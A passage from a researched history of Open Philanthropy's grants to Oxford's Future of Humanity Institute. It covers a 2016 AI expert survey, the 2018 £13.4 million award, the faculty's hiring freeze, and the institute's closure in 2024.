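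Saunders and colleagues suggested ways to reduce the human labor required, such as making the agent look for catastrophes early or calling the person only when it reaches unfamiliar situations. Robotics researchers are still working on this problem. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a system in which a trained program decides when to intervene and what to do, with a person as a backup, because earlier methods generally left both decisions to a human operator. Another robotics paper, *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), cites the Atari study.

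William Saunders and Girish Sastry joined FHI as interns in the quarter after the grant, so it could have supported them. But FHI's Owain Evans had already co-written a paper on human involvement in reinforcement learning, and the team thanked FHI and the Future of Life Institute without mentioning Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute's money came from its 2015 competition, and Open Philanthropy had provided about a sixth of the competition's funding. Open Philanthropy may therefore have helped pay for the study through one or both grants, or it may not have paid for any of it.

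### A survey of AI researchers

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues thanked Open Philanthropy, FHI and the Future of Life Institute in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). But they ran their survey in May and June 2016, nine months before the grant, and published the results in May 2017, so the grant can have paid for little more than the final analysis and writing. They did not say which award they meant, so Open Philanthropy may have supported the project in some other way.

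The survey team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. The team asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It drew a probability curve from each respondent's three estimates, then averaged the curves. The average was a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061.

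These numbers depended heavily on the wording. The team asked other respondents a logically very similar question, when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the 50% estimate was 122 years. On the original question, respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia gave 30 years, compared with 74 for those who had done so in North America. Non-respondents had more citations and longer careers on average, but neither seemed to affect respondents' forecasts.

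The survey gave FHI's concerns some support. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%, and 48% wanted society to give more priority to reducing AI's risks. But when shown an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the dangers of highly advanced AI, 63% thought working on the problem then was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

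Bostrom had helped run a similar survey in 2012 and 2013, reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It used an easier standard, asking about machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. A separate survey in 2017 used almost the same question as Grace and colleagues, and its median date among AI experts was 2061, compared with 2057 in theirs. Other researchers later surveyed people working in machine learning for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Agreement between surveys does not make the forecasts accurate, and Dafoe, who cited Grace and colleagues in his agenda, warned that the respondents were not experts at forecasting.

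The survey respondents' estimate for mathematics now looks far too late. They gave AI a 50% chance by about 2059 of routinely proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, including coming up with the theorems itself. By 2026 AI systems were solving famous open problems, and had reached the required standard of proof more than 30 years before that date. People had posed those problems, however, so solving them does not test whether AI can choose good theorems for itself.

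FHI reported that the survey ranked 16th on a list of the most discussed papers of 2017 across all fields.

### Bostrom's own work

Beckstead had hoped the grant would increase Bostrom's output. In early 2017 Bostrom began a project on what the AI safety community could do if human-level AI arrived soon. He spent part of the spring advising people involved in AI policy. He also spoke to the G30, a group of senior figures in finance, and to the heads of leading Chinese technology companies. By the end of the year he was co-directing the Governance of AI Program.

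Nick Bostrom's article on openness in AI development appeared in a journal in 2017, but the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had released a version in 2016, according to the list of technical reports in its *Archived Papers*. He also wrote a 2018 paper on public policy and superintelligent AI with Dafoe and FHI's Carrick Flynn. None of this shows a clear increase in his research, though a little over a year is a short time to judge someone who took about five years to produce *Superintelligence*.

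The donor who compared AI safety organisations every December planned to weigh each one's 2017 research against its budget, but FHI asked to be left out. The donor was disappointed, because FHI seemed to have an impressive list of publications and might have been a strong candidate for donations. The donor still commented briefly on the Atari study in the review, praising the researchers for publishing their conclusion that the method would not scale.

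## July 2018 to 2026: the larger award, the hiring freeze and the closure

In July 2018, sixteen months after the general support grant, Open Philanthropy recommended a series of awards to FHI worth up to £13,428,434 over three years, about eight times the first grant. Spread evenly, this would have given FHI nearly £4.5 million a year, more than three times its forecast spending for 2017. It was the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, according to Oxford University's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute*. Less than six years later the university closed FHI, which had never spent a large part of the money.

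### The terms of the award

Open Philanthropy committed £6 million at the start and made the rest depend on FHI's success in hiring. Unlike the general support of 2017, the awards were specifically for work on biosecurity, macrostrategy and risks from advanced AI. The largest parts went to biosecurity researchers, the Governance of AI Program and a new training programme under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt.

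The training scheme, the Research Scholars Programme, brought promising young researchers to FHI for two years. Sandberg recalls that FHI's job advertisements had attracted plenty of applicants, but that many seemed too narrow and had little interest in connecting their research with other people's. The award covered the programme's costs until 2021 and offered full funding to up to eight graduate students at Oxford.

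The published totals differ because Open Philanthropy kept revising them. An earlier version of the grant description, on Good Ventures' website, gives a maximum of £13,328,434, which matches the £13.3 million in the announcements. Open Philanthropy last revised that version in September 2019. It changed its own page again in December 2020 and January 2021, and the maximum there is exactly £100,000 higher.

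Open Philanthropy also lists the award at $12,250,810, the amount it had committed by January 2021. The pound was mostly worth between $1.20 and $1.35 in those years, so this comes to about £9.1 million to £10.2 million. Between a quarter and a third of the maximum therefore remained uncommitted. The committed sum had reached $12,066,810 by September 2019 and rose by only about $184,000 over the next sixteen months. The extra £100,000 could explain most of that rise. FHI seems to have unlocked very little of the conditional money after the award's first year or so.

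### From the first grant to the second

Good Ventures described the 2018 awards as a "renewal" of earlier support, and Beckstead investigated them, as he had the 2017 grant. The new money also enlarged the Governance of AI Program, which the first grant had helped to fund. In the Future of Humanity Institute's announcement, Beckstead said the institute had made "major contributions" to the study of risks from advanced AI.

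Open Philanthropy's 2018 page is only a few paragraphs long. It has no list of strengths and doubts like the one from 2017, and no account of whether the additional reserves had been useful or what the new junior researchers had produced. It is therefore an inference that the first grant led to the second, though a fairly safe one, since Beckstead had more than a year to see what FHI did with the first grant and then recommended eight times as much. But he had admired FHI's work before the first grant, and he might have recommended a large sum in 2018 whatever the junior staff had achieved.

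In 2017, Open Philanthropy's staff had worried that too much of FHI's value came from Bostrom. The largest parts of the new award went to teams with other leaders, which is consistent with that worry, though the staff did not give it as a reason.

Open Philanthropy gave FHI two more rounds of support in 2020. *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* records $939,263 in February for doctoral students. Two grants totalling £1,298,023 ($1,586,224) followed in May for more research scholars. A committee on effective altruism grants, rather than Beckstead, investigated both rounds. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons of the May grants much as it had in "past writeups on the matter". Of its earlier pages on FHI, only the one from March 2017 discusses pros and cons at any length. Its public explanation in 2020 was therefore probably still the case it had made for a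 £1.6 million grant to a small institute, although FHI had grown a good deal since then.

### Growth and the freeze

At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. The Governance of AI Program became its largest team. In March 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk for general readers. FHI's biosecurity team noticed the coronavirus outbreak early and warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. Other researchers set up a forecasting service that reached 10,000 users a day and advised several governments.

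Some work came directly from the posts that Open Philanthropy was funding. The journalist Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Owain Evans and two research scholars produced a test of whether AI systems give truthful answers, which major developers still use.

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. Ough, who interviewed many former staff, dates the hiring freeze to late that year and reports that FHI occasionally negotiated exceptions. Sandberg blames much of the unspent money on the freeze and, before it, on the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments, but he gives no figure. If Open Philanthropy committed no more after January 2021, the £3.2 million to £4.4 million it had not committed by then is a rough minimum for the unspent money, because FHI may not have spent everything it received.

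The award was a poor fit for FHI. Open Philanthropy wanted the institute to recruit in biosecurity and AI governance, but Sandberg says the faculty's rules made it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines other than philosophy. The hiring condition at least let Open Philanthropy use the uncommitted money elsewhere.

FHI's employment practices made the freeze more damaging. FHI hired people on contracts of two or three years, so that it could take a chance on unusual candidates and part with those who did not work out. Sandberg estimates that it offered extensions to perhaps 30% of its staff on these contracts. At that rate, an institute with 40 such staff and no new recruits would have about 12 left after three years. Ough reports that FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level by June 2022, though part of the fall came from the governance team leaving.

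#### Why the faculty acted

Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the freeze and related measures were an attempt to throttle FHI's work. The university answered his detailed questions with a brief general statement that did not mention the freeze, so the account of its motives comes mostly from FHI's side.

His reporting suggests some less hostile explanations. FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told him that the faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI's staff also irritated administrators in small ways, such as using Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelling without risk assessments. Once they bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving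 the faculty to pay the monthly charges. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

The university's procedures were slow as well. FHI's administrators once counted 308 emails spent getting a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it, and they named that amount of work "the Oxford". During the pandemic, a donor offered to pay for an expansion of the forecasting service, which its leader, Jan Kulveit, wanted to use to warn countries about a second wave. The plan involved hiring outside software engineers. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, and the expansion never happened.

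According to Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), FHI's staff made a list of threats to the institute in 2019, and many staff members suggested administrative obstacles, including a hiring freeze. Open Philanthropy became involved when FHI asked it to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy for the institute. Staff told Ough that this was badly received.

### Working around the faculty

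The governance team, already known as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), was FHI's largest group. It became independent in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, although Open Philanthropy had intended part of the 2018 award to help FHI keep the team.

Open Philanthropy continued to fund FHI. Its 2021 grant of $3,121,861 for early-career researchers went through the university, so it may have been one of the negotiated exceptions to the freeze. Another $400,000, for administration and operations, went through Effective Ventures, the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support* dates this grant to November 2021. Open Philanthropy also gave Effective Ventures £1.5 million for an office that FHI shared with other organisations. It did not explain why it used Effective Ventures, but a charity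 could pay these expenses without sending every bill through the faculty.

Leaving out the office, Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | $115,652 | Biosecurity |
| March 2017 | $1,995,425 | General support |
| July 2018 | $12,250,810 | AI, biosecurity, macrostrategy and training |
| February 2020 | $939,263 | Doctoral students |
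| May 2020 | $1,586,224 | Research scholars |
| 2021 | $3,121,861 | Early-career researchers |
| November 2021 | $400,000 | Administration and operations |
| Not stated | $30,000 | Survey of economists |

These total $20.4 million, of which the 2017 grant was just under a tenth. Open Philanthropy awarded or committed that amount, but FHI spent less than the total.

### The closure

Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. In his letter to Bostrom, which he later showed to Ough, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought it well-meant but told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

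In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email he had written in 1996, which contained a racial slur and a racist claim about intelligence. He published it himself with an apology. The university suspended him while it investigated, and he could not contact colleagues or work for FHI. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere.

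FHI's senior staff had meanwhile been looking for a way to save the institute. They considered appointing a chief executive to manage it under Bostrom's research direction, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university. Many were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford, and none of the plans succeeded. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining contracts, according to FHI's closing statement. The university closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

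Bostrom says the university told him that it did not have the capacity to manage FHI, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. In its statement to the Oxford Times, the university said only that it regularly considered "the best structures for conducting our academic research", and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work. The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, which partly supports Bostrom's account. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, who had taken part in an earlier review of FHI's position at Oxford, called the relationship "already highly dysfunctional" by the time of that review. The same person doubted that the affair had helped FHI win allies, which it badly needed by 2023.

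The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied large questions about the future and had close links to effective altruism, outlived FHI in the same faculty. Ough describes it as more conventional and easier for other academics to understand. Its survival suggests that the faculty could tolerate research of this kind, and that FHI's conduct and size had a good deal to do with its closure.

### What FHI thought it got wrong

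Sandberg describes the final years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he also admits that FHI made several mistakes. It put too little effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with its faculty. It misjudged, sometimes badly, how people elsewhere in Oxford would take its messages. And it kept the informal habits of a small group for too long as it grew. Sandberg was at FHI almost from the beginning and warns that his account is not unbiased, but Cotton-Barratt's letter and Ó hÉigeartaigh's comments support his point that FHI neglected its relationship with the faculty.

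Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, went further, telling Ough that much of FHI's research was of low quality and perhaps harmful to the understanding of global risk. She thought FHI treated dangers such as AI and pandemics too separately and paid too little attention to the institutions that produce them. She also called Bostrom's leadership autocratic, and said a good philosopher's stubbornness is a poor quality in someone running an institute in a political environment. Sandberg accepts some of the criticism of management but none of the criticism of the research.

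Sandberg concludes that long-term money with fewer restrictions on topic is "more valuable than big funding". FHI's early experience of studying insurance models to pay its staff supports this. The 2018 award is weaker evidence. It shows that a large sum can go unspent, but a smaller, longer grant with no conditions would have run into the same hiring freeze. From 2020 FHI lacked permission to hire, which no funder could give. A donor considering a similar institute would need to examine the host's willingness to make appointments as closely as the length of the grant.

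### After FHI

GovAI, once part of FHI, has continued to operate since the institute closed. In 2024 Sandberg called it one of the leading institutions in AI governance, which had by then grown from a small team based mainly at FHI into a network of research institutes around the world. Other former FHI staff went to AI companies, think tanks and government. By 2025 Ord and some former colleagues had joined Forethought, an Oxford non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI and is not affiliated with the university.

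After the closure, Bostrom's website listed him as principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. He published *Deep Utopia*, a book about a world in which superintelligent AI has turned out well, and told Ough he had had his "fill of academia". When asked whether FHI had been a success, he said it was too early to tell.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, continued to fund AI governance at Oxford through another part of the university. In March 2025 it recommended £4,251,555 over four years for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*. That is more than two and a half times the 2017 grant to FHI. The money is for students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics who work on the technical side of AI governance.
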